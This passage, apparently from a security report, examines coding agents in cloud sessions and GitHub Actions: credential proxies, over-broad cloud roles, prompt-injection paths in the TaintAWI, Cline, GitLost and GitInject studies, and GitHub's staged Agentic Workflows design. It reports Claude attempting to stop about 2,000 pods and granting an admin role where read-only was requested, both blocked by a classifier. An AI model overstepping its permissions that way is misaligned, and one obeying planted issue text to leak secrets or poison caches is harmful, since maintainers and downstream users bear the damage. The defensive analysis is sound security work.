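In a Claude Code cloud session, the developer's GitHub login stays on Anthropic's servers. When the agent pushes its repair of the date test, the push goes through a proxy:

1. Git, running in the virtual machine, sends the push to the proxy with a limited credential.
2. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the push. It refuses to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch, such as a tag, which often marks a new release.
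3. If the push is acceptable, the proxy replaces the limited credential with the developer's real token and forwards the push to GitHub.
4. GitHub applies the repository's own rules and accepts or rejects the push.

As with other injected keys, the agent never has the real token. The proxy also handles requests to GitHub's API and refuses those for repositories not attached to the session, even if the developer's token would allow access. A developer can weaken these protections by storing a personal GitHub token as an environment variable.

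When Anthropic introduced the proxy, it checked that a push went only to the branch configured for the session. The July 2026 documentation still described this limit, but by November, Anthropic was telling users that the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Anthropic now recommends setting that limit with branch protection on GitHub. Without that protection, a cloud session could put code into production if the shop's main branch deploys automatically.

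GitHub lets its Copilot agent write to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of the pull request where someone asked for its help. The agent can't run `git push` itself, approve a pull request or merge one. The person who requested the change can't approve it either, so if the repository requires approval, it has to come from someone else. GitHub also holds back the repository's automated workflows until a person with write access approves the run, although an administrator can turn off this requirement.

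### What stays on the laptop

A hosted agent starts with a fresh copy of the repository, so it can't reach the developer's home folder, SSH keys, saved cloud logins or other projects. It also lacks the laptop's access to the company network. Like Terok's container, a hosted machine would have helped in both Anthropic's phishing exercise and the deletion of 48,000 files.

Claude Code can upload a repository from the laptop to the cloud if the repository isn't on GitHub or doesn't have Anthropic's GitHub app installed. Anthropic says a full upload includes the history of every branch and uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. It would therefore include a password that someone committed and deleted years ago.

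On macOS, Linux and WSL, Claude Code does not upload uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials, such as `.env`. On Windows outside WSL, it uploads uncommitted changes whatever the file's name, so developers using it that way need to set aside any private edits before they start a session.

### Other customers, colleagues and the provider

Different customers' hosted machines may share hardware, so the provider has to isolate them from each other, typically with gVisor or virtual machines. Customers can't easily check how well this isolation works, so they largely have to trust the provider.

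Colleagues often have more access to an agent's data than other customers do. Anyone who uses a shared Claude Code environment can read its variables and setup script. They can't read its network secrets, but the proxy adds those secrets to matching requests in every session, whoever started it. A junior developer's agent could therefore use an administrator's key. OpenAI warns that agents in a shared environment can access the same files and credentials, and recommends separating environments by user or type of work.

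The provider also keeps data after the temporary machine stops. Claude Code saves the files on an idle machine, pauses it and may later reclaim it. When the user reopens the session, Anthropic restores the conversation but not the commands that were running. Anthropic doesn't list unpushed files among what it restores, so it is safer to push finished work. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* lets Enterprise team administrators choose between keeping cloud conversations indefinitely and deleting them after 90 days.

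Turning off network access doesn't close every connection. Claude Code still has to contact Anthropic to reach the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave the virtual machine this way. GitHub traffic has its own path, and so do connectors, which link the agent to services such as chat or a document store. An agent with "no network access" could still send text to a service if the user has enabled a connector that can write to it. A team that needs a closed environment also has to remove the connectors.

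### Connections that outlast the task

A hosted agent needs access to the repository, and that access may last long after the task ends. A developer can connect GitHub by letting Claude Code send the token from the laptop's GitHub tool to Anthropic, which stores it in encrypted form until the developer removes it. Until then, any cloud session the developer starts can work on any repository the token covers, even if the developer wanted help with only one.

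Claude Code can also watch a pull request after the first task has ended. With auto-fix on, the agent responds when a test fails or a reviewer comments, and it pushes a fix if it finds a clear one. It may use the developer's GitHub account to reply to comments, with a label showing that Claude Code wrote the reply.

In some repositories, a comment can start a deployment. Teams that use Terraform Cloud or Atlantis, two tools for managing cloud infrastructure, may have set this up on purpose. An agent replying to a reviewer could then unintentionally change live systems, because it posts from the developer's account, which the automation recognises. Anthropic advises teams to check for such automation before turning on auto-fix, and to consider leaving auto-fix off where a comment can start a deployment.

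GitHub reduces the risk from comments by showing Copilot only those written by people with write access. This excludes comments from strangers on a public repository, but a malicious instruction could still come from a colleague's stolen account.

Some companies run hosted agents on their own machines, which keeps the code and traffic inside their network. They have to provide the isolation, network limits and Git credentials themselves, and they can't use Anthropic's network secrets. GitHub recommends its own machines for Copilot because each session gets a fresh one. It recommends that companies using their own machines choose ones that last for only one job. A machine in the company's own cloud account may also have a role, which can give the agent far more access than the repository does.

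### How a cloud role gives an agent access

When a program asks a cloud provider to read a file or delete a server, the provider checks the permissions of the identity making the request. That identity may belong to an employee, or it may be a machine identity, which belongs to a server or program. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) explains that each rule in an access policy has four parts: who may act, which actions the rule covers, which resources it applies to, and whether it allows or denies those actions. For example, a shop's rule might allow its reporting program to read the orders table.

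An administrator can group permissions in a role and attach the role to a server. The provider then gives temporary credentials to programs on that server, and an agent running there can usually obtain them too, without anyone giving it a key. Goel gives the example of an agent that uses its container's Amazon credentials to open file storage while it processes untrusted code from a repository.

Roles often become too broad through wildcards, which grant many permissions at once. On Amazon's cloud, `s3:*` allows all 106 actions on the S3 file storage service, and a single `*` allows every action on every service. Administrators can also use the provider's ready-made policies, but the provider can change these later. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally changed a policy meant only for viewing information about stored files so that it also allowed reading the files.

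Some permissions let an agent gain additional permissions. One allows it to take on a different role. Another allows it to assign a role to a service, so the agent may be able to start a server with greater rights than the agent has and act through that server. A team working out what an agent can do therefore has to include every role the agent could take on or assign.

### Why a broad role can make a sandbox almost irrelevant

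A sandbox limits what a program can do on its own machine, but the provider carries out a cloud request on other machines. An infrastructure agent's total reach is roughly:

what the agent can damage = what the sandbox lets it change ∪ what its role lets it change

The symbol ∪ means that an action counts if it is in either set. Suppose the shop puts an agent in a micro-VM with a role that can manage every database. The agent can delete the production database with one request to the cloud provider. The micro-VM still works as intended, and the egress filter lets the request through because the agent needs to reach the provider's address to do its job.

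A stronger sandbox would not lower the shop's yearly bound of 480 hours. Letting the role change only the test database would lower the bound to the time needed to repair that database. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent likewise didn't have to break out of anything, because the token it used allowed it to delete the data.

The sandbox still protects the host and limits outgoing traffic. A proxy that reads the agent's requests could also block deletions, but narrowing the role's permissions is usually simpler because the team doesn't have to maintain a second set of access rules alongside the provider's own.

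### A study of serverless roles

People grant overly broad roles even to programs with simple, fixed jobs. In a July 2026 study, Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined 789 open-source serverless applications for Amazon's cloud, which consist of small functions that the provider runs on demand. They searched the code for every request to a cloud service, worked out which permissions those requests needed, and compared them with the permissions the developer had granted.

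One study found that 47.7% of the applications it examined had more permissions than they needed. A task management application had five functions that used the same table. Each function needed only one permission, but all five had the same six, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. The average is a poor guide to a typical application, because more than half had no excess permissions and a single wildcard can add hundreds. Applications that used one policy for all functions had about 96 times the permissions they needed, compared with 3.6 times for those with a separate policy for each function.

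In 18.8% of the applications, unnecessary permissions could help an attacker gain further access. This is the most worrying result for anyone tracing a blast radius, because a compromised function in these applications could eventually do more than its listed permissions indicate.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta didn't study agents, so the 47.7% isn't an estimate of how many agents have excessive roles. Their sample contains only public projects, and companies may review roles for live systems more carefully. The analysis may also have missed some requests in the code, which would make the excess look larger than it is.

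The study is still useful evidence of how people grant access. Many developers gave a function more access than it needed, even though its needs were visible in its code. An agent's needs are harder to predict, so developers are probably more tempted to use wildcard permissions.

A team can start an agent with a read-only role and add permissions when a real task fails without them. Giving each task its own role also helps. For example, an agent that investigates slow servers doesn't need permission to create servers.

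### Two actions blocked at Anthropic

Anthropic has described two cases in which its own agents nearly misused broad cloud access. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together on a cluster of connected machines. Claude had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of GPUs while they were running AI training jobs. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

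In the other case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked the action because the role granted far more access than the request called for. Anthropic says that in each case Claude then either found a safer way to continue or checked with the user.

The billing case could have caused harm long after the session. Whoever received the role would have kept administrative rights until someone noticed, and nothing would have looked broken. Reviewing the new role's permissions would catch such a mistake better than testing whether the billing page opens, because the page opens with either an administrative role or a narrower one.

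Anthropic chose these examples to show that auto mode works. The company doesn't say how many similar actions the classifier missed, so the examples can't establish how reliable the classifier is. But they show that the agents had enough access to attempt serious damage, or at least that nobody relied on the role to stop them. A role limited to the agent's own jobs would have protected the other pods. A rule preventing the agent from granting administrative rights would have stopped the billing mistake, even if the classifier had missed it.

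### Shared company agents

Some agents work for a whole company under one identity, as in the earlier example of the contractor and the confidential project. Goel describes a similar agent that helps developers across an organisation. The developers can use it to obtain private code and reach internal services that they couldn't access themselves.

A shared agent also makes a stolen account more dangerous. Suppose an intruder takes over the account of a contractor who can read two repositories. If the agent can read 200, the intruder can ask it to search all of them, summarise the useful parts and send the result elsewhere. Each step looks like ordinary assistance, and the intruder doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

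Goel's main remedy is a delegated token, which limits the agent to the rights of the user who asks. Such tokens don't fully protect confidential information in a group chat. If an authorised employee asks about a confidential project and the agent answers in the channel, everyone there can read the answer, including people who don't have access to the project.

According to Anthropic, Claude Tag, its agent for the workplace chat service Slack, works in channels under the organisation's shared identity, not an individual member's. Claude Tag sessions don't receive a company's centrally managed Claude Code settings, so a company that uses those settings to run a security check before each command can't rely on that check in a channel.

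For an agent like this, a cautious team would grant only the access that every member of the channel already has:

access for the channel's agent = rights of member 1 ∩ rights of member 2 ∩ … ∩ rights of the last member

If an agent in a shared channel is limited to the access that all members have in common, one guest with few rights can reduce that access to almost nothing. A company may then prefer several small channels, each with its own agent and access, to one agent that everybody can use. It also has to recalculate an agent's access when someone joins the channel, because the new member gains that access.

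## How build and release pipelines expose the agents that run in them

A stranger may be able to start an agent in a build pipeline and also write the text it reads, whereas an agent in a workplace channel takes its requests from members of that channel. The machine that runs the pipeline agent also holds the team's credentials. Most of the research on this concerns GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service.

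### How a pipeline run works

Suppose the shop's repository is public and the team wants new issues sorted automatically. The run follows roughly the sequence that Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*:

1. A customer opens an issue. GitHub records an event, which includes the issue's title, text and author.
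2. GitHub searches the repository for workflow files that respond to this event. A workflow file is the team's list of what to run and when.
3. The file defines one or more jobs, and GitHub gives each job a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine.
4. The job receives a workflow token, a temporary credential for the repository. The workflow file can limit the token, for example to reading code and editing issues.
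5. The runner carries out the job's steps in order. A step either runs commands from the workflow file or calls an action, a reusable component that often comes from another repository. The team can also pass secrets to a step, such as a key for publishing releases.
6. The job can hand its results to a later job, or save downloaded packages in a cache so that other runs start faster.

Workflow tokens often have more rights than the job needs. According to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, a workflow in a project created before February 2023 gets write access to everything in the repository unless someone has specified otherwise. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) counted 102,235 repositories of Python packages whose workflow files permit excessive rights. That figure is an upper bound because the scan had no access to repository settings, where a team may have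 made the token read-only.

Teams store secrets for a whole repository or organisation, and GitHub (2026) acknowledged in March that this makes them difficult to use safely.

### What a run can access when an outsider starts it

Outsiders usually propose code through a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub offers two triggers for these pull requests, which have similar names but grant very different rights. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares them.

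With `pull_request`, GitHub uses the workflow file from the pull request itself. The outsider may have edited that file, so GitHub gives the job a read-only token and withholds the team's secrets. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub uses the file from the repository's default branch, and the job gets the repository's token and secrets. This is safe if the job only adds a label or posts a comment. But some teams have the job fetch the outsider's code and run its tests, which gives that code access to the team's secrets.

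| Trigger | Who can start the run | Token and secrets | Access to the main branch's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the main branch | People with write access | The repository's own | Read and write |
| Schedule | GitHub, at a set time | The repository's own | Read and write |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | Read-only token, no other secrets | Saves only to a separate cache |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | The repository's own | Read-only since June 2026 |
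| New issue or comment | Anyone who can post | The repository's own | Read-only since June 2026 |

Attackers were using these triggers before agents became common in pipelines. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) lists several cases that affected Python packages. In December 2024, for example, attackers published malicious releases of the Ultralytics package, and one analysis traced the break-in to a `pull_request_target` workflow.

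In June 2026, GitHub changed its standard action for fetching code to refuse the most common unsafe uses of `pull_request_target` (GitHub, 2026). The same day, it introduced rules that limit which people and events can start a workflow (GitHub, 2026). It then announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that public repositories would block this trigger unless the team explicitly allows it. None of these changes affects the shop's issue-sorting workflow, because that workflow is started by a new issue, not by `pull_request_target`.

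### What changes when one step is an agent

An ordinary script can safely handle an issue filed by a stranger if it treats the text only as data, for instance by searching the title for the word "refund". When the same title goes into an agent's prompt, it can carry a prompt injection, so the stranger can try to manipulate the agent without changing any code or finding a flaw in a script.

No maintainer has to be present either. The issue may arrive overnight, and the agent can finish its work before anyone on the team has read it.

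The agent can also interfere with the steps around it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a run shares one trust domain by default, with no boundaries between the parts. Keys are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the runner can read. An agent with a shell can therefore look for credentials meant for another step, or change a file that a later step will execute. GitHub built a separate product, Agentic Workflows, to put boundaries between these parts.

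Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd*, a report for Aikido Security, that the actions for Claude Code and Codex normally run only when someone with write access triggers them. Each action has a setting that removes this limit. A team that wants the agent to help with issues from the public has an obvious reason to use it, since most people who open those issues lack write access.

Agents in pipelines are now common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection in live workflows, searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to the Claude Code Action, 2,200 to the Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Some of these files may never have run, so the figures don't show how many agents are in use. Wang and colleagues had found 5,212 workflows with the Claude Code Action in the spring, but they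 left out forks, so the difference overstates the growth.

### Two ways for a stranger's text to take effect

Wang and colleagues call the resulting weakness agentic workflow injection. An outsider's text enters a model's prompt and then influences either the agent or the rest of the workflow, which acts with the team's authority. They distinguish two patterns and illustrate both with a workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository.

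In that workflow, the first job gave Codex the title and text of a new issue and asked it to choose labels. A second job applied the labels Codex chose, using the repository's token. The team had allowed any GitHub user to trigger the agent.

In the first pattern, prompt-to-agent, a planted instruction leads Codex to misuse its tools during the first job. In the second, prompt-to-script, Codex uses no tools. The planted text only changes its answer, and the script in the second job acts on that answer. Taking away the agent's tools would prevent the first pattern but not the second, because the script would still act on whatever the model wrote. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

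A template that GitHub offered for summarising new issues had a more serious prompt-to-script flaw. It inserted the model's summary into a shell command as raw text, so part of a summary could run as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but the fix didn't change the copies already in other repositories. Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still had the old version.

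### Who may call a reusable action

The researchers first collected 1,033 actions described as AI-assisted and recorded whether each one sends text to a model, passes the model's answer on, and limits who may trigger it. A language model did most of this classification, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions. The researchers checked the most widely used actions by hand.

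Only 21 of the 1,033 actions had explicit controls on who may call them. That proportion overstates the risk, because the total includes 301 actions that don't use a language model and counts every action equally, regardless of how many users it has. The Claude Code and Codex actions, which account for roughly three quarters of all references to the ten most widely used actions, are both among the 21, though such controls help only if the team leaves them on.

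### How the detection method works

To find weak workflows, the researchers built a tool called TaintAWI. It uses taint analysis, a standard technique that marks untrusted data and follows it through a program. The tool only reads workflow files and never runs them. For each file, it works as follows:

1. It divides the workflow into jobs and steps, and draws a graph of how data can move between them, for example from one job's output into another job's script.
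2. It marks every piece of text that an outsider could have written, such as an issue's title, a comment or a branch name.
3. It follows the marked text through the graph. If the text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, the tool records a prompt-to-agent path.
4. If the text reaches any model's prompt, it marks the model's answer as untrusted too. If that answer reaches a script that can change something, the tool records a prompt-to-script path.
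5. It discards every path that an effective guard blocks, such as a check that the person who opened the issue has write access.

The tool reports a weakness when both parts of this condition hold:

weakness = an outsider's text can reach an agent or a script that acts on the model's answer, and no guard keeps outsiders from triggering it

A sentence in the prompt telling the agent to ignore suspicious instructions doesn't count as a guard, because the model reads that sentence together with the attacker's text.

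The researchers confirmed 496 weaknesses from TaintAWI's reports. When they switched off the rule that treats a model's answer as untrusted, the tool found only 103 of them. When they instead removed the links that carry data between steps, jobs and workflows, it found 89. Four existing scanners each found between 66 and 78, but this comparison favours TaintAWI because the confirmed cases came from its own reports.

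### What the study found

Wang and colleagues ran the tool on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. In 881 workflows, an outsider's text could reach an agent or a script in one of the two ways. Guards blocked the path in 362 of these, and the tool reported the other 519 as weaknesses. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and confirmed 496. Other people had already reported 153 of those, which were still unfixed, and the remaining 343 were new.

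Nearly all the effective guards were built into the action. These guards protected 335 workflows, while only 56 had a check added by the workflow's author. The results for individual actions also suggest that built-in guards matter. The shares below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Action | Built-in control on who may trigger it | Workflows using it | Confirmed weaknesses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
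| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code base action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The guards probably explain only part of the difference. Many workflows that use AI Inference are designed to handle issues from strangers, and some are copies of the same faulty template. AI Inference also normally sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, leaving the rest to the workflow's scripts, rather than acting as an agent. Most of the 496 weaknesses are therefore prompt-to-script cases, and only 103 involve text that reaches an agent with its own tools.

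The title or text of a new issue was an entry point in 429 of the 496 cases, compared with 50 for the title or description of a pull request. GitHub's new block on `pull_request_target` would therefore leave most of these weaknesses open.

### What "exploitable" means in the study

The 496 confirmed cases count as exploitable under the study's threat model, which is its set of assumptions about the attacker and the systems involved. The attacker is an outsider or a contributor with few rights who can open issues, propose changes or post comments, but can't edit workflow files, change the repository's settings or read its secrets. GitHub, the runner, the model provider and any sandbox around the agent are assumed to work as intended.

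Under these assumptions, "exploitable" means that an attacker can trigger the workflow and get text to something that can act on it. It doesn't mean that anyone attacked the repository, or that the model would follow the planted text. Newer models often wouldn't, but a stranger can keep trying by opening more issues. Wang and colleagues also warn that some attack paths may be hard to use in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow always fails.

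The possible harm varies widely. In 391 cases, the workflow could change something on GitHub, such as by adding a wrong label or editing a pull request. In 307 cases, the path led to a shell command or another tool, which could be much worse. The categories overlap, and the study doesn't rate each case's severity.

Many of the affected repositories also appear inactive. When notifying maintainers, the researchers prioritized 187 of the 343 new cases, choosing repositories that had at least one star from another user or one successful workflow run. The remaining 156 apparently had neither. Of the 187 repositories, 102 offered no private way to report a vulnerability. The researchers sent full reports for the other 85 and received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases.

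However, TaintAWI misses some weaknesses. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised and found that 13 were genuine. TaintAWI also follows only text that the workflow file passes on, so it would probably miss an agent that receives an issue number and fetches the text itself. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the agent fetch the text as a safer arrangement, if its fetching commands are limited. Daelman is less optimistic. When Aikido tested the Claude Code Action without its limit on who could trigger it, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged token, even when Claude had fetched the text with its own tools.

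### The Cline case as a chain of privileges

Cline makes an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editor or use from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its team added a workflow that used the Claude Code Action to sort new issues. The team had set it to run for any GitHub user and had given the agent a shell. The company's own account, Cline's *Post-mortem*, and the one by the security researcher who found the weakness, Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, agree on how a stranger's issue could lead to a release:

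| Link in the chain | Access it had | How it opened the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user | Could open an issue | The title became part of the agent's prompt |
| Issue-sorting agent | Shell commands on the runner | Commands could save files in the main branch's cache |
| Shared cache | Stored packages for several workflows | The nightly release job loaded packages from it |
| Nightly release job | Publishing credentials | Altered packages could run in the job and copy the credentials |
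| Publishing credentials | Could publish ordinary releases as well as nightly ones | Developers install Cline's updates, often automatically |

The agent's workflow token could read the code and edit issues but couldn't push changes, and the only other secret in the job was the key to the agent's model provider. However, the agent's job could affect the release job through the cache, which any workflow on the main branch could write to, even if its file had no reference to caching. A team that listed only the token's rights and the key would have missed this connection and estimated a very small blast radius.

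The cache had some protection, since a job couldn't overwrite a saved entry. But GitHub discards old entries when the cache is too full, so an attacker who could run commands could fill the cache to force out old entries, then save new ones in their place.

Cline's nightly credentials could also publish ordinary releases. The two marketplaces for its editor extension link a token to the publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both nightly and ordinary versions. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to a single package, but Cline published both kinds of release under the same package name.

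Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach Cline, which acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day, someone sent Khan an anonymous message claiming to have working credentials. He warned Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

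On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's computer. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Cline found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions or changes to its source code. The person who used the token could have published malicious code instead.

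Cline had told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. That rule applied to the release workflow, but npm accepts a package from anyone with a valid token, so the intruder didn't need approval.

It isn't certain that the intruder entered through the agent. Khan tested the first step of the attack in a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed his planted instruction in every attempt. He also found failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February that looked as if someone had tampered with the cache. But he calls the agent only the most obvious way in, and Cline doesn't identify the intruder in its statement or show how they obtained the token.

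### The separation that would have broken the chain

The most useful single separation would have been between the cache and the release job. If the nightly job had downloaded fresh packages instead of loading them from a cache that the issue-sorting job could write to, commands in the issue-sorting job couldn't have reached the publishing credentials this way. This would have held even if a stranger had complete control of the agent, and it would also have helped if the intruder had tampered with the cache through another workflow. Cline's ordinary release job already ran without the cache, and Cline has now removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials, which adds a few minutes to each build.

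Taking away the agent's shell would also have broken the chain as described and protected the key to the model provider. Cline concluded that giving an agent a shell in such a workflow is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". But the release job would still have trusted files from any other workflow that a stranger could influence.

Separate credentials for nightly releases would not have prevented the theft, but the intruder could then have published only a bad nightly version, which fewer people install. Cline now publishes to npm with short-lived OIDC tokens, so a thief can no longer use a stolen token eight days after a failed clean-up. Altered code inside the release job could still publish a bad version while the job runs.

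GitHub has since closed this route by default. Under *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that an outsider can start may load files from the main branch's cache but not save any there. This rule would have covered Cline's issue-sorting job. A team can opt out for individual workflows, and the rule applies only to the cache. Jobs can also exchange files as artifacts, the stored results of earlier runs, and GitHub warns that an artifact may contain an outsider's code. A release job that runs an artifact without checking where it came from has the same weakness as Cline's nightly job.

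## Keeping secrets and write access away from agents in pipelines

In the Cline case, a stranger's text could give access to the publishing credentials because the agent's job shared a cache with the release job. GitHub Agentic Workflows is designed to prevent this by keeping secrets and write access away from the agent. The product runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions and entered public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). A team describes a task in a text file, and a compiler turns the file into a workflow with fixed permissions, stages and network rules. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse even the channels it is allowed to use.

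### One run, from a new issue to a label

Suppose the shop rebuilds its issue-sorting workflow this way and lets the agent add labels and post one comment:

1. A customer opens an issue, which starts the workflow. By default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access can start a run, so the shop has to open this workflow to everyone. A preparation step shortens very long text and removes links to unapproved sites.
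2. The agent starts in a container with a token that can only read. A separate container holds the key to the model provider and relays the agent's requests to the model. Another holds the keys for outside tools.
3. The agent's internet traffic passes through a firewall with a list of approved addresses.
4. To add a label, the agent calls a tool that writes the request to a file. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
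5. The agent exits, and its job uploads the file. In a separate job without write access, a second model looks for leaked secrets, planted instructions and malicious code.
6. If the second model finds no threat, another job, which has write access to issues, checks the requests and carries them out.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the final checks. The writing job confirms that each request has the right form, counts the requests of each type and cleans their text. If a request targets another repository, the job also checks that the team has allowed it. The job contacts GitHub only after these checks. The job treats the model's answer as data with a fixed form, which removes the main route for prompt-to-script attacks.

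By default, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows one new issue, one comment and one pull request per run. But the limits apply to each run separately, so a stranger who opens 50 issues could still cause 50 comments.

Cleaning leaves code blocks unchanged, and the search for secrets can miss unfamiliar formats, so a password could still end up in a public comment.

In public repositories, GitHub also hides content below a trust level called "approved" from the agent by default. A team member can raise an outsider's issue to that level with an approving reaction, as GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance explains. The shop can have someone check each issue first, or lower the required level and let the agent read outsiders' text that no one has checked.

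### What still holds when a layer fails

GitHub divides these protections into three layers. Each layer limits the damage when a layer above it fails, but depends on the layers below it. The table is based on GitHub's *Security Architecture*, with examples added.

| Layer | What it controls | Example of a failure | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (top) | The order of the stages and what passes between them | The team allows more kinds of writes than the task needs | The agent has no write token and stays in its container, but the writing job carries out the unnecessary requests |
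| Configuration | Which parts run, how they connect and which keys each one gets | Someone gives the agent's container a key that can write | The containers stay separate, but the agent can use the key directly and skip the staged writes |
| Substrate (bottom) | The virtual machine, its kernel, the containers and the firewall | A kernel flaw lets the agent out of its container | Perhaps only the writing job, which usually has its own machine |

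A configuration mistake is probably the most likely of these failures, because it takes only one badly placed key. The compiler can catch some mistakes, such as by rejecting workflows that give the agent write permissions in strict mode.

### Tool access and isolation

GitHub describes a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility" in running agents without secrets. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the state of the repository. An almost empty container would be safer, but the team would have to reinstall everything inside it and open the firewall to more download sites.

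As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent use programs already installed on the runner. From inside its container, the agent can read much of the runner's file system but not change it, and selected folders are hidden. The runner's home and temporary folders remain writable in this mode, so earlier steps in the job shouldn't leave keys there.

The agent also has to reach its model, which it does through a proxy that adds the key to its requests. As with other forms of secret injection, the agent can use the key but can't copy it, so any code in its container can still spend the team's money through the proxy. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to verify who is calling.

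### Logs at the boundaries

GitHub logs activity wherever the agent's work passes from one part of the system to another. The firewall logs the addresses the agent contacts, the model proxy logs requests to the model, and the tool gateway logs tool calls. GitHub also logs sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables. Anything the writing job creates normally includes a link to the run, so a maintainer can trace a strange comment back to it.

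These logs help a team reconstruct what happened. GitHub points out that it can also block traffic wherever it can observe it, and it plans to add more such controls.

### Changes up to October 2026

The specification is still a working draft. The 1 October version includes several changes that affect how much a team can rely on the design.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the original rule, under which any detected threat stops the workflow before it writes anything. Since May, the specification has also included a warn mode, in which the writing job still posts a suspicious comment or opens a suspicious pull request but adds a visible warning. The job turns a suspicious push to an existing branch into a new pull request, and blocks actions such as merging or adding labels. A warning is reasonable for a pull request that somebody will review, but it does little for a comment that contains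 private code, because everyone can already read the comment.

The agent can now also request more powerful actions. ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported that in the early preview, a person always had to approve an agent's pull requests. In April, GitHub added an experimental option to merge pull requests after set checks, and in August it added one to approve workflow runs that are waiting for permission. If a team enables these options, putting write access in a separate job no longer guarantees that a person decides whether to merge or approve.

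In March, GitHub also made the separation stricter by dividing the agents' saved memory by trust level. A run that handles strangers' text can read files from more trusted runs, but the files it writes shouldn't reach them. This addresses the kind of shared storage that connected Cline's two jobs.

In September, GitHub added rules to address a weakness in the shared working folder. The agent can write to this folder, and a trusted component that holds a GitHub token later runs Git there. An agent could set up a folder that looks like a different repository. The component must now check the target repository against the team's list of allowed repositories before it pushes. GitHub acknowledges that the agent can still influence what goes into an allowed repository.

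### GitLost

In July, the security company Noma demonstrated a flaw it named GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent could read the organisation's private repositories and post a public comment. Without stealing a key or breaking out of a container, Noma planted a request in a public issue, and the agent copied the contents of a private file into its reply.

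Staged writes didn't prevent this, because the workflow allowed the agent to post one comment. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that no change to the code can fix the flaw. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow planted text, but a team can limit what the agent can read. If the token covers only the public repository, the agent has nothing private to post. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* confirms that filters can only narrow the access a token gives. Setting the limit in the token is safer than relying on the filter, whose list of repositories defaults to "all".

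At the end of September, GitHub updated the specification to list leaks of private data to public places as a threat. A workflow that can process private data must now restrict public destinations unless the team opts out, which strict mode does not allow. This should block the combination behind GitLost by default.

### How GitInject tests live workflows

Many teams run agents through the standard Claude Code, Codex or Gemini actions, without GitHub's staged design. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test such workflows under real conditions. For each run, the software creates a new GitHub repository, installs the workflow, submits the planted text, waits for the result and deletes the repository. Where possible, it measures success by what changed on GitHub. A model judged whether reviews had missed a flaw, and the researchers checked every verdict.

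The researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The agents started automatically, without a maintainer's approval. Not every scenario applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. The researchers ran each combination five times per model and counted it as successful if the attack worked against at least one model.

| What the attack aimed to do | Successful combinations | Access it relied on |
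|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 5 of 10 | A key that the agent's commands could read, and a place to post it |
| Make a code review miss a flaw | 5 of 6 | Text that the reviewing agent took as guidance |
| List the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 | A login that covered more than one repository |
| Run up the model bill | 4 of 4 | The ability to start the agent |

Every provider had at least one serious weakness in the tested configurations. On GitHub, all five repeats of each test gave the same result. With only five runs, though, an attack that failed every time could have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that worked every time could have a rate as low as 57%.

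### Rule files from unmerged contributions

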